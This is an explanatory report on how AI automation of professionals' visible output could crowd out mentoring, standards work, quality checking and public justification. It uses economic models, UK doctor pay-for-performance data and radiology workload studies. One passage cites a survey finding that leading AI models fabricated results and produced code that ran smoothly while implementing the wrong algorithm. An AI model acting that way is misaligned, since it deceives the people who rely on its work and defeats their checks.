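# When AI automates the visible output of expert work: the risk to mentoring, community upkeep, quality assurance and public justification

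## What does an expert's job include besides the visible output?

Outsiders know engineers, doctors, lawyers, scientists and mathematicians mostly by what they produce, such as reports, diagnoses, contracts, papers, proofs and computer code. But these experts also train their successors, keep shared institutions running, check one another's work and explain their conclusions to the people affected. Hardly anyone measures this other work, and clients seldom pay for it directly. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now make many of the products quickly and cheaply, but it is less clear what will happen to the other work, because the same people have always done both, often at the same time.

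In a fictional example, a structural engineer inspects a 1960s parking garage whose owner wants to put solar panels on the roof. Three weeks later the owner receives a thirty-page report with load calculations, photographs of cracked concrete, a recommendation to strengthen four columns, a signature and an invoice. As far as the owner can tell, producing this report is the engineer's whole job.

During those three weeks the engineer also did work that the garage owner doesn't see. She took a graduate trainee to the inspection and made him guess which cracks mattered before she told him. She spent two evenings on calls with the committee that revises the design standard her report relies on. She checked a colleague's calculations for a footbridge and found a load he had left out. She also spent a day explaining to a city inquiry into a collapse elsewhere why she had once approved a similar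 design.

The engineer is fictional, but real engineers have these extra duties. The code of ethics of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) includes duties to promote mentorship, share knowledge with current and future engineers, and educate the public about what civil engineers do. The engineering firm GMS describes mentoring by its senior staff as the foundation of employees' development, and had seven people on standards committees in a recent cycle. The best known of those standards, ASCE 7, sets the minimum loads that American buildings must withstand. More than 350 volunteers serve on its main committee and subcommittees, according to *Structure* magazine. Some volunteer for much of their careers. ASCE (2026) profiles Ronald Hamburger, who joined a Californian engineers' association soon after starting work and decades later chaired the committees behind the 2016 and 2022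 editions. A garage owner who buys an engineer's report doesn't pay these volunteers, though the report would be worth little without the standard.

### The visible core and the four invisible obligations

The *visible core* of a profession is the part of its work that yields a countable product, such as a proof, report, diagnosis or piece of code. The core is *legible*, meaning that an outsider can easily see, count and compare it. A funder who understands no mathematics can still notice that one department published forty papers and another twelve. The *invisible obligations* are the duties that sustain a profession but that few people measure or pay for:

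- Mentoring is the training of successors, largely by working beside them. A senior lawyer goes through an associate's draft contract and explains why one clause would fail in court.
- Community maintenance keeps a field functioning: organising, editing, welcoming newcomers, sharing problems and maintaining common tools. A mathematician runs a weekly seminar and keeps a public list of open problems.
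- Quality assurance means checking that work is correct and fit for use, by review, audit, refereeing or supervision. A radiologist rereads a sample of a colleague's scans, looking for missed tumours.
- Public justification means giving reasons for a conclusion to those it affects, and answering for it. A government flood scientist stands up in a village hall and explains why one street is on the new risk map.

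The boundary between visible output and the rest of the work depends on the job. If a firm sells independent checking as a service, the check is itself a visible output. Members of a profession may also disagree about what their visible output is for. The mathematician William Thurston, for example, thought theorems mattered mainly as a route to human understanding. Still, the distinction is good enough for most jobs most of the time, and it matches what employers and funders count.

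### Why call them obligations?

Professions have an obligation to train newcomers because of what the public has given them, whereas a plumber who never trains an apprentice has broken no promise.

*The Social Drama of Daily Work* (Schneewind, 2024) explains for historians the sociologist Everett Hughes's distinction between two things society can grant an occupation, *licence* and *mandate*. An occupation has licence when society accepts its claim to do certain work, to earn a living from it and to decide who may practise. It has a mandate when it can also tell everyone else how to behave, and even how to think, in its area. In Schneewind's example, the masons who built an early modern fortress wall had licence, while the engineers who designed it and claimed to understand the geometry also had a mandate.

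A profession with a strong licence has a monopoly on judging its results. Patients cannot easily tell a skilled surgeon from a lucky one, so Hughes replaced "let the buyer beware" with the motto *credat emptor*, "let the buyer trust". Doctors discuss a colleague's possible mistake out of the patient's hearing. Once outsiders have agreed to leave judgement to the profession, they depend entirely on its members to check one another properly, which makes checking a duty.

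*The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018) describes a "grand bargain" between professions and society. Because nobody can know everything, citizens and the state trust each profession to look after a body of practical expertise and let it provide certain services, often to the exclusion of others. 2Civility's *The End of (Our) Profession?*, a review of the book for lawyers, quotes the terms more fully. In return for exclusivity, fair pay, independence and respect, professionals are expected to keep their knowledge current, train their members, set and enforce standards for their work, act honestly and put clients first.

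The bargain, as professionals understand it, explicitly includes training and quality control. It also includes keeping a field's knowledge current, which is a good part of community maintenance. Public justification is harder to find. The nearest terms are good faith and a "reassuring" service, but professionals can reassure people without giving them reasons. The Susskinds complain that professions are opaque, sometimes because the work is hard to follow and sometimes, they suspect, on purpose. Public justification therefore probably has the weakest basis in the bargain of the four obligations, which matters if time gets short.

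No one formally signed the bargain between a profession and society. In *Professionalism and Medicine's Social Contract*, Cruess and Cruess (2014) point out that parts of medicine's bargain are written into licensing laws and codes of ethics, while the rest consists of what each side expects of the other. Breaking it still has consequences. When the British public and government came to believe that doctors had failed to regulate themselves, the government took back some of the authority it had delegated. But that penalty fell on the whole profession. A single doctor or engineer who skips a committee meeting loses nothing comparable and may gain some free time.

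The Susskinds would not regret the end of the bargain. They think the professions are unaffordable for most people, old-fashioned in how they share knowledge, and bad at spreading their best expertise beyond a few. They compare professionals to a maker of power drills, whose customers want holes in walls and would accept them from a better device. 2Civility reads the book as treating trust, training and regulation as secondary to the need for knowledge. If that's right, the obligations are burdens that come with one way of delivering expertise, and there is no reason to miss them once a cheaper way exists.

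This argument is persuasive for some mentoring, since nobody needs to train successors for work that no person will do. It is much less persuasive for checking and justification, because a machine's report on a garage roof can also be wrong, and somebody has to answer to the people who park underneath.

### How work disappears from view

Sociologists were studying uncounted work long before AI could write reports. In *Invisible Work*, Arlene Kaplan Daniels (1987) argued that people ordinarily use "work" to mean what they have to do to get paid. She was mainly concerned with women's unpaid labour, but the overlooked activities she identified also included maintaining and developing institutions, which is roughly what a standards committee does.

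Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as a finished object or someone's straining muscles, and the choice of indicators is negotiable. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, her introduction to the same journal issue, summarises the ways they thought work could become invisible. Sometimes the worker goes unseen, like a domestic servant whom the household treats as a non-person. Sometimes people see the worker but overlook the task, as with much of nursing. Sometimes people judge the work only by formal indicators and miss whatever those indicators omit.

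Well-paid experts are rarely invisible themselves, but some of their work is. The engineer's half hour with her trainee is visible to the trainee but not to a firm that tracks reports per engineer, because it looks like part of a site visit and the firm doesn't record it separately. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that later researchers have challenged the older theory by asking to whom such work is invisible. For the professions, it matters most whether the work is visible to whoever sets budgets and decides what to automate.

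Apple closed its corporate library, which Nardi considered among the best in industry, during a round of budget cuts in the 1990s. In a last attempt to save it, a senior executive was shown around, but remarked that the engineers should already know all this. Nardi blames the closure partly on how little of the librarians' work was visible. She says reorganisations often eliminate valuable work in this way, because nobody allots time or staff to a task they don't know exists.

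Michael Muller's study in the same issue is closer to the present subject because it involved automation. He looked at telephone operators at US West, a large American phone company. Managers thought of directory assistance as one standard call repeated all day, and an early design for partly automating it followed that view. The design was poor because operators spent much of their effort helping customers who had only a vague idea of what to ask for. Muller and his colleagues then divided the conversation differently between machine and operator, and the new version beat the first prototype on customer acceptance, operator acceptance and time per inquiry. Operators are not a profession in Hughes's sense, and this was one company. But the study suggests that ignoring hidden work can spoil even the efficiency gain that automation was supposed to bring, and that the damage can sometimes be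 repaired once someone examines that work.

The obvious remedy is to make the work visible, but this has drawbacks. Some nurses encountered them when they drew up a standard classification of nursing tasks. Much of their work had left no trace in medical records, and hospitals had included its cost in the price of the room. A list of tasks could win recognition, but it could also help managers monitor the work and specify it in detail, so its designers had to leave parts vague to protect nurses' discretion. Any work left off a supposedly complete list then becomes even harder to see. Nardi draws a similar lesson from research on office work, where informal favours and small adjustments stop working once people have to account for all of them. A firm that required every engineer to log four mentoring hours a month would get the logs, but it might not get useful mentoring.

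### What AI produces now, and what follows for the rest

As of December 2026, AI systems can produce much of the core visible output in several fields, sometimes beyond what human experts have managed. In mathematics, they have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, in some cases with a *formal proof*, which is written so that a computer can check every step. In software, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In written research, *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which surveys developments up to June 2026, describes one system that generated complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. But the survey also found that even leading models still fabricated results and missed errors, that generated code could run smoothly while implementing the wrong algorithm, and that fully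 automated systems did not yet consistently meet the standards of major publication venues.

*The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* (2025), a sociology paper, argues that language models take over invisible routine tasks such as editing, summarising and first drafts, and leave people the visible and relational parts that carry prestige. This reverses the claim that AI automates the visible part, though much of the disagreement is over words. Clients never watch a first draft being written, but the draft is a step towards the report they pay for, so here it belongs to the core. A more awkward point is the paper's doubt that anyone will pay workers for occasional moments of brilliance once the reliable routine work has gone, a doubt that could also apply to occasional mentoring.

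In *Are Profound Changes for the Profession Ahead?* (2016), Mark Golden, then executive director of the American National Society of Professional Engineers, took a hopeful view that predates current AI. He argued that delegation and software had strengthened the grand bargain. Paralegals did the research, so lawyers could concentrate on strategy. Drafting software, supervised by a licensed engineer, was better than drawing by hand. The professional no longer did everything but was still responsible for the outcome. This is a reasonable account of what happened to the core. But in Golden's examples the freed hours go to more valuable work for clients, and he doesn't mention any going to trainees or committees. He also observes that the assistants who took on routine tasks were often novices on their way up. Doing those tasks trained them, and that training may be lost when a program does the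 tasks instead.

AI may also free up less time than either side expects. In *Why the author matters*, Suleymenova and Gribble (2026) argue that AI has given academics a new kind of invisible labour, because they must work out how far to trust each text they read and defend judgements that once needed little explanation. Their opinion piece is based on observation and does not measure the hours involved. If they are right, AI output increases the demand for checking and justification while saving time on writing.

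Automating an expert's visible output could leave either more or less time for the invisible obligations of the job, and the two outcomes would be observably different. If automation helps, experts who produce their reports, scans or proofs faster should spend more time teaching, reviewing, explaining and looking after their field. If it hurts, the saved hours will go into still more output, as economists' theories of incentives predict, and the teaching and checking that used to come along with the product will shrink.

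## Why would faster output draw effort away from unmeasured work?

An engineer who can write a report in half the time could spend the saved hours with her trainee instead of writing more reports. There are at least four reasons why she might not. They're easy to confuse because all of them can lead to less teaching or worse checking, but they need different remedies, so it helps to know what each would look like in practice.

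### Four mechanisms

Experts may shift their effort to whatever their employer rewards. If a firm pays or promotes engineers by the number of reports they finish, and a tool doubles the reports they can finish in an hour, an engineer who spends an hour with a trainee gives up twice as many reports as before. Economists call this the *multitask problem*. If this is the cause, unmeasured work should decline most where pay follows output most closely, and only a little among people on flat salaries. The decline should also be reversible, since the engineer still knows how to teach and would do more of it if the firm changed what it rewards.

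Other unmeasured work is a *by-product* of some task and disappears when that task is automated. Novices can lose the training they get from routine tasks, even though nobody decided to stop teaching them. This loss should appear even where everyone has a flat salary and plenty of free time. It should depend on which task the firm automated, and it may take years to show. Changing how people are paid wouldn't help unless someone also found juniors another way to practise.

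Extra output can also overload the people who check it. A journal editor who never uses AI may still receive three times as many papers. Total hours of checking should then go up, while the time spent on each paper goes down and the queue grows. Firms may respond by checking less often. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models companies that save money by letting AI carry out several steps in a row, with a person checking only the final output. That person then has to catch mistakes from every step in a single check.

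Income from visible output often pays for work that nobody buys directly, which is called a *cross-subsidy*. A firm that charges $10,000 for a report can afford to let a senior engineer sit on a standards committee. If competition from AI pushes the price down to $2,000, the firm may end the committee work even though the engineer has time for it and wants to do it. The loss would probably depend on how far prices fall rather than on how much faster the work gets. Budgets for training posts and professional activities would probably shrink first, while institutions that fund such work separately, for instance from a public grant, would probably avoid the loss.

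Several of these causes can operate in the same office at once, so a researcher couldn't tell from a fall in mentoring alone which ones were responsible. The researcher would also need to know how the experts are paid, what their product sells for, how long the queues are and which tasks the juniors used to do.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard theory of how rewards redirect effort. It was written to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage, even where employers can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. One of its examples is the American debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever was on the test.

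In the simplest version of the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into a measured task, t1, and an unmeasured task, t2. The effort costs her C(t1 + t2). Only the total matters, so an hour of one task is exactly as tiring as an hour of the other, and each extra hour is more tiring than the last. The employer benefits from both tasks but observes only t1, with some error. The employer therefore pays a basic wage, β, plus a bonus, α, for each unit of measured effort. Leaving aside a deduction for the risk that comes with an uncertain bonus, the worker ends up with:

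α·t1 + β − C(t1 + t2)

Suppose she moves one hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one. Her total effort is the same, so the work is no more burdensome, but her pay rises by α. She gains by moving the next hour too, and the one after that, until t2 is zero. This happens with any positive bonus, however small. A larger bonus makes her work longer in total, but all of the work is on the measured task.

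Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a point, and need extra incentives only to go beyond it. A worker on a flat salary will put in that much effort, and since she doesn't care how it divides between measured and unmeasured work, she is willing to follow her employer's wishes. For example, an engineer might be content to work 30 hours a week, and her firm might ask her to spend 20 of them on reports and 10 with a trainee. A bonus for reports might raise her week to 40 hours, all of them on reports, so the firm would gain 20 hours of report writing and lose all the teaching. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing to the employer without some of the unmeasured work, the best bonus is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

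t2 falls to zero only under strong assumptions. Real tasks aren't perfect substitutes, and many experts like teaching. In the more general model, the result depends on whether doing more of one task makes the other harder or easier. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one, but if doing one makes the other easier, the bonus can increase effort on both.

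When a senior lawyer teaches by correcting real drafts, teaching is a by-product of contract work, and paying her for contracts indirectly pays for teaching. Once software produces the drafts, she has to take time away from contracts to teach. Automation could therefore make the two tasks compete for her time, and a previously harmless pay scheme could start to discourage teaching without anyone having changed it.

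In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, employers have three options. They can reward the neglected task, if they can measure it. They can weaken the rewards for competing tasks, so that a worker gives up less by doing the neglected one. Or they can split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to another on a salary. Splitting works well in a factory, where one employee can run a machine and another maintain it. It is less promising for mentoring, because much of what a trainee needs is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by working beside someone who has it, and a full-time mentor who no longer does the work may gradually lose it.

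Some business patterns fit the theory. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees had a stake in the long-term value of their restaurant and kept at least 90% of its sales after royalties. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales. These patterns illustrate the theory but don't test it, since other theories might explain them too.

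### A worked example

A slightly more realistic expert cares about mentoring for its own sake. Suppose she works 40 hours a week, spends m of them mentoring and writes reports in the rest. She finishes a reports per hour and earns w for each. Mentoring is worth 10·ln(m) to her, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the first hours matter to her a great deal and later ones less and less. She chooses m to make this total as large as possible:

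w·a·(40 − m) + 10·ln(m)

Another hour of mentoring is worth 10/m to her and costs her w·a in lost pay. She stops mentoring when the two are equal, so m = 10/(w·a). If she writes one report an hour and earns 1 for each, she mentors for 10 hours and writes 30 reports. The table shows what could happen after AI doubles her speed.

| Situation | Reports per week | Hours of mentoring |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 10 |
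| Speed doubles, pay per report unchanged | 70 | 5 |
| Speed doubles, pay per report halves | 60 | 10 |
| Speed doubles, firm wants only 30 reports | 30 | up to 25 |
| Speed doubles, firm dismisses one of two experts | 60 (the same total as before) | 10 in total, down from 20 |

An expert paid per report might use AI to write two reports an hour instead of one. If the pay per report stays the same, each hour with a trainee now costs her the pay for two reports, so she halves her mentoring. If the pay per report halves, an hour of writing earns what it did before, and she has no reason to change how much she mentors.

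If the firm wants only 30 reports, they take her 15 hours instead of 30, and her free time rises from 10 hours to 25. In the model she would spend all of it on mentoring, since she has nothing else to do. In a real office she might not. *What Capital After Labor* (Shin, 2026) lists hidden leisure and second jobs among the possible uses of saved time.

The loss of unmeasured work is hardest to notice when a firm dismisses an expert. For example, two experts together used to write 60 reports and spend 20 hours mentoring each week. With AI, one of them can write all 60 reports in 30 hours and still mentor for 10, so the firm dismisses the other. A survey of how the remaining expert spends her week would show no change, although the firm now provides half as much mentoring.

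So the same tool can halve mentoring, leave it unchanged or more than double it, depending on pay, demand and staffing.

The example can also show overload and the loss of a cross-subsidy. If a colleague spends half an hour checking each report, 30 reports take 15 hours and 70 take 35, which is nearly a full working week for someone whose own job may not have become any faster.

For the cross-subsidy, suppose the price of a report falls to a quarter while speed only doubles. The formula gives 20 hours of mentoring, because an hour spent on reports now earns half as much. But in the remaining 20 hours she would write 40 reports and earn 10 a week, down from 30. If she runs her own practice, and rent and insurance cost 20 a week, she has to write 80 reports to cover them. That takes all 40 hours, leaving none for mentoring. An expert on a secure salary would not face this problem.

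In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Gans asks a similar question about whole jobs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which could grow to fill the day. Gans thinks this can happen. When a service depends on several essential steps, time saved on one can improve the others. For example, a lawyer who no longer reviews documents can think harder about strategy. But if customers don't want much more legal work, firms will need fewer lawyers. Firms may also combine the remaining tasks in one broad role or divide them among specialists.

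I would expect Gans's hopeful case to help some obligations more than others.

Experts could well spend the time they save on explaining results to clients or checking work before delivery, because both improve the service. But training a successor or sitting on a standards committee doesn't benefit the client who is currently paying.

### What happened when Britain paid family doctors by results

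The best-studied large test of the theory is a pay scheme unrelated to AI. In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied up to 25% of family doctors' income to targets such as recording the blood pressure of patients with heart disease. In the worked example, this is like raising w, the pay for a counted task, whereas AI raises a, the speed. In the formula, w and a affect mentoring only through their product, so raising either should reduce unrewarded work in the same way.

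In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues looked for this shift in effort in the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They chose 23 activities that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it didn't. Some were measurements, such as cholesterol tests, and others involved prescribing or vaccination. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years before the scheme was announced, then compared the projection with what doctors did. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

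| Type of care | Year 1 (2004–05) | Year 3 (2006–07) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Unrewarded measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, rewarded care improved sharply and unrewarded care stayed close to its trend. By the third year, unrewarded care had fallen below trend, which is the direction the multitask model predicts. It was still improving, but more slowly than before.

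The result also depends heavily on the projections. Before the scheme, the share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood glucose test on record rose from 25% to 46% in two years. It reached 78% by the third year of the scheme, which counts as a shortfall because the earlier trend projected to 91%. Perhaps the money distracted doctors, or perhaps such a steep rise was bound to slow. Six of the 23 rewarded activities had also fallen below their projections by then, which suggests that some of the slowdown was not due to neglect. Because the scheme started everywhere at once, Doran and colleagues had no practices without it for comparison.

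*Record rewards* (Sutton, Elder and colleagues, 2008) found no such shift in 315 Scottish practices. It examined how often they recorded blood pressure, smoking, cholesterol, body mass index and alcohol use. For patients with the targeted diseases, the scheme raised the recording of rewarded items by 19.9 percentage points and of unrewarded items by 10.9 points. The version published in 2010 reported "no obvious evidence of effort diversion".

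The two findings may be compatible. The Scottish data cover only the first two years of the scheme, and the English shortfall became clear in the third. The tasks also differ. A nurse who already has a diabetic patient in the room can ask about alcohol or record a weight in another minute, so rewarded and unrewarded work are easier to do together. Several of the English activities that fell behind were blood tests, which take longer. The only unrewarded activity that clearly exceeded its trend in the English data was recording the weight of patients with osteoarthritis.

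Steel and colleagues (2007), in *Quality of clinical primary care and targeted incentive payments*, found a similar pattern between 2003 and 2005. Achievement on rewarded activities rose from 75% to 91%. Other activities for the same diseases rose from 53% to 64%, but care for diseases outside the scheme rose only from 35% to 36%. Unrewarded work seems to have improved more when it was close to something the doctors were paid for. By analogy, a senior's teaching may fare better when it happens while checking a paid report than in an unpaid seminar.

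The newest review, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), brought together 30 studies. It found that activities that were never rewarded were on trend after one year and 1.9 points below trend after three. This looks like Doran's evidence again rather than independent support, because all 19 of those activities come from a single paper and divide into nine measurements and ten treatments, just as Doran's do.

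Ho and colleagues give clearer evidence about the rewarded work, where the typical gain over trend was 6.1 points after one year but only 0.7 after three. When the government stopped paying for an activity, its recorded quality typically fell 12.8 points below trend within three years. An employer who starts paying for mentoring should probably expect to keep paying for it. It's unclear how much of the gains and the fall came from changes in care and how much from changes in record-keeping.

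Evidence from the United States supports the theory even less. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010) compared medical groups before and after a large insurer introduced performance pay, using other groups as a control. They found neither a major improvement in quality nor notable disruption to care. But Roland and Campbell (2014), in *Successes and failures of pay for performance in the United Kingdom*, wrote that the British payments increasingly seemed a distraction, narrowing doctors' attention and leaving less room for what patients wanted to discuss. Roland had advised the negotiators who developed the scheme, so he had no obvious reason to disparage it.

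Strong rewards probably pull some effort away from unrewarded work, but the effect in medicine was small and slow, and doctors' professional standards may have limited it. One reason mentoring or committee work could suffer more is that a conversation with a trainee usually leaves no record that somebody might later inspect. The neglected tasks in the medical research did leave one, because researchers could study only the unrewarded care that practices entered in their computers.

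### When good output no longer reveals skill or care

The multitask model takes for granted that measured output tells the employer something worth knowing. AI may weaken that assumption. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest, which could be a hiring test, a race for a grant or a competition for promotion. Each contestant divides effort between creative work, such as finding a new approach to a problem, and mechanical work, such as trying many settings until one scores well. The expected score is the sum of two parts:

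score = ν(creative effort, ability) + ξ(mechanical effort, AI capability)

The employer sees only a person's score. Able people gain more from creative effort than others do, but everyone gains equally from mechanical effort, which better AI makes more productive.

While AI is weak, contestants need creative effort to do well, and abler contestants find it easier to score highly, so the score reveals ability. As AI improves, mechanical effort becomes the easier way to gain points. Past a certain level of AI capability, all contestants rely entirely on mechanical effort and choose the same amount of it, so the score no longer reveals ability. Even before that point, competition leads weaker contestants to do more mechanical work than they would without it, which Qiu and colleagues call performance manipulation.

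They tested part of the model on nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. A language model read each script and counted the creative and mechanical techniques in it, and people and other language models checked the counts. High-ability contestants used more creative techniques (about 50% more in one passage of the paper, about twice as many in another) but about the same number of mechanical ones. They also scored roughly 4% higher on a standard measure of accuracy, so scores did reflect ability when AI was weak.

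All of these competitions took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the data support only the first half of the argument, and the collapse is still a mathematical prediction. The model also assumes that AI helps with mechanical work but not creative work. That line is hard to draw now that AI systems prove long-open conjectures. But if AI can do the creative part too, scores should be even less informative about the person who submits them.

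Qiu and colleagues recommend larger prizes for the top performers, to make creative effort worthwhile. This is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives, which addresses a different situation. A bigger prize can encourage creative effort because that effort raises a contestant's score. Mentoring a colleague doesn't raise the score, so a bigger prize would only increase what a contestant gives up by spending time on it.

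The same difficulty can arise after hiring. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes satisfactory work much easier but careful work only somewhat easier. They base this on studies of writing and customer support, in which AI helped weaker workers most. A firm can't observe care directly, so it has to pay enough for good results to make care worth the effort. When AI widens the gap in effort between satisfactory and careful work, the firm has to pay more for those results.

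In an invented example, a good result is worth 25 to a firm. Careful work always produces one and costs the worker 10 in effort, while casual work succeeds 60% of the time and costs 6. To get careful work, the firm has to pay at least 10 for a good result, which leaves it a profit of 15. Casual work would leave it 9, so it pays for care. Now AI cuts the effort of careful work to 8 and of casual work to 2. The firm must then pay 15 to make care worthwhile for the worker, and its profit falls to 10. It makes 13 if it pays 2 for casual work instead, so it stops paying for care.

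The firm therefore stops paying for care. Careful work would create more value in total (17 against 13), but too much of that value would go to the worker. The firm's profit is also lower than the 15 it made before AI. Fahn and colleagues show that workers may adopt the tool anyway if the choice is theirs, and that the jobs firms redesign this way lose discretion, verification and responsibility for quality. They have not tested the model on data from real firms.

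## When technology saved radiologists time, where did the time go?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, and their visible output is the written report on each one. Technology saved time in their field well before AI did. During the 1990s, hospitals began to replace film with digital archives called picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), which let doctors open a scan on a screen instead of fetching the film. If people tend to spend saved time on neglected work, hospital doctors should have ended up with more consultation and teaching.

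### What happened when film disappeared

A surgeon who wanted to see an X-ray film usually had to go to the radiology department, because there was only one copy, and often discussed the case with the radiologist while there. According to an article by the Cleveland Clinic, these visits fostered good relations and improved care. The conversations happened because the surgeon had come for the film, and nobody scheduled or paid for them.

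*Impact of filmless radiology on frequency of clinician consultations with radiologists* (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 1999) compared the rate of in-person consultations at the Baltimore Veterans Affairs Medical Center before and after it gave up film. The rate fell by 82% for general radiography (ordinary X-rays) and by 44% for cross-sectional imaging such as CT, which shows the body in slices. The hospital was doing more scans than before. Reiner and colleagues attributed most of the fall to how easily clinicians could now see the images themselves.

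Surgeons and radiologists could end up talking less without anyone deciding that they should. Pay is unlikely to explain the drop, because veterans' hospitals employ their doctors on salaries. The drop may have been smaller for CT and similar scans because they are harder to read. A surgeon can often read an X-ray of a broken wrist alone, but is more likely to want help with several hundred images of an abdomen.

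Much of the saved time belonged to the clinicians, who no longer had to visit the radiology department. *Impact of filmless imaging on the frequency of clinician review of radiology* (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 1998) found that clinicians estimated their own saving at 44 minutes on average. How they used that time is unknown, but they ordered more scans. *Effect of filmless imaging on the utilization of radiologic services* (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 2000) found that examinations per inpatient day in Baltimore rose 82%, from 0.265 in 1993 to 0.483 in 1996. Baltimore's radiologists had more scans to report and fewer visits from clinicians. The increase was 38% at a similar veterans' hospital in Philadelphia that still used film, and 11% across all veterans' hospitals. This comparison makes it more likely that the filmless archive encouraged extra scanning, although two hospitals can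 differ in many other ways.

The consultation figures are weaker evidence, since they come from one hospital with no comparison. They also cover only in-person conversations, and some advice may have moved to the telephone. Some of the missing visits probably mattered little, if the surgeon only wanted the film. Useful advice may therefore have fallen by less than the 82% fall in visits.

Radiologists elsewhere still recognised the problem. In Diagnostic Imaging's *PACS reveals its dark side* (2003), Dr Baker, chair of radiology at New Jersey Medical School, was delighted that his department's archive had ended the chronic loss of films and, he thought, improved teaching. But he feared that doctors who saw only written reports would come to see radiologists the way they see piano tuners, as people whose skill they use but whom they don't know as colleagues. He also admitted that some radiologists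 had chosen the specialty to keep their distance from patients and other doctors, and would welcome the new arrangement.

### What the relative value unit counts

American hospitals had little financial reason to replace the lost conversations. They commonly measure a doctor's output in *relative value units* (RVUs). Each medical service carries a set number of units, more for a complex scan than a simple one, and both payments and productivity targets can depend on the total. A radiologist who reads a chest scan alone in ten minutes earns the same number of units as one who spends half an hour on it with a trainee. In *Workload And Burnout*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, a radiologist named Waite points out that consulting with clinicians earns no units either. Some radiologists have proposed separate credits for teaching.

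In *Evaluating RVUs as a measure of workload for use in assessing fatigue*, Krupinski, MacKinnon and colleagues (2015) observed three radiologists reading 100 cases and found that cases took significantly longer on average when trainees were present. So a radiologist who teaches produces fewer relative value units (RVUs) in the same time, which is a simple example of the multitask problem.

The Association of Academic Radiology set up a task force on the balance between high scan volumes and work that earns no RVUs. *Balancing High Clinical Volumes and Non-RVU-generating Activities in Radiology, Part I* (DeSimone, Lanser and colleagues, 2025) describes the current situation, and *Balancing High Clinical Volumes and Non-RVU Generating Activities in Radiology, Part ll* (Mazaheri, Whitman and colleagues) discusses what departments could do about it. The task force was not neutral, since its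 mission was to emphasise the value of non-RVU work as well as to evaluate it. Still, a professional body felt it needed to make this case, which suggests that departments were not already convinced of the work's value.

### How much of the day goes on reading scans?

Estimates of how radiologists spend their time differ widely. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) reports on a study in which an observer followed 14 staff radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area for about 154 hours. They spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images, 12.7% deciding how to carry out scans that other doctors had requested, and 43.8% on other work such as procedures, teaching, meetings and consultations. The rest was personal time.

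Other studies found that radiologists spent more of their time reading images. *Managing radiology's 'complex, demanding and disruptive' work environment*, in Radiology Business, describes a month of observation at the University of Wisconsin in 2015. Six neuroradiology fellows, who are doctors in advanced training, spent 53% of their time on interpretation and 37% on tasks such as phone calls and meetings. In *Quantification of Non-Relative Value Unit ("non-RVU") Generating Activities Performed by Academic Radiologists*, Long and Sereni logged 100 hours of work by 16 radiologists in Massachusetts in 2023. Work that generated RVUs took up 54% of the time. Patient care that generated none took 19%, and computer problems took 11%, so not all of the time that goes uncounted in RVUs is worth protecting.

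Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers classify tasks. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) averages the Vancouver figures with those of another study and reports that radiologists spend 66.7% of the day performing and interpreting scans. That figure includes procedures, which the Vancouver team counted separately from interpretation. Teaching is just as hard to classify. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, British consultants (senior specialists) spend 48% of their time reporting on scans and 23% teaching or supervising, but both totals include the 17% of their time they spend reporting with a trainee in the room.

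Very short tasks are also hard to measure. Health Imaging's *Interruptions in medical imaging* describes a study of paediatric radiologists in which 70% of interruptions lasted a minute or less. An observer could easily miss a forty-second question from a surgeon, or record it as reading time.

### Is teaching shrinking?

Those studies show how radiologists divided their time at one moment, so they can't show whether teaching has declined. The most useful figures on that come from *2008 to 2020 Saw More Radiologists Involved in Teaching*, a news summary of research on academic radiologists. In 2008, trainees took part in 35.3% of the average teaching radiologist's workload. That share fell to 26.3% by 2019 and to 24.5% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. More radiologists were teaching by then, so the total amount of teaching may not have fallen, but the average teaching radiologist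 did a larger share of the work without trainees.

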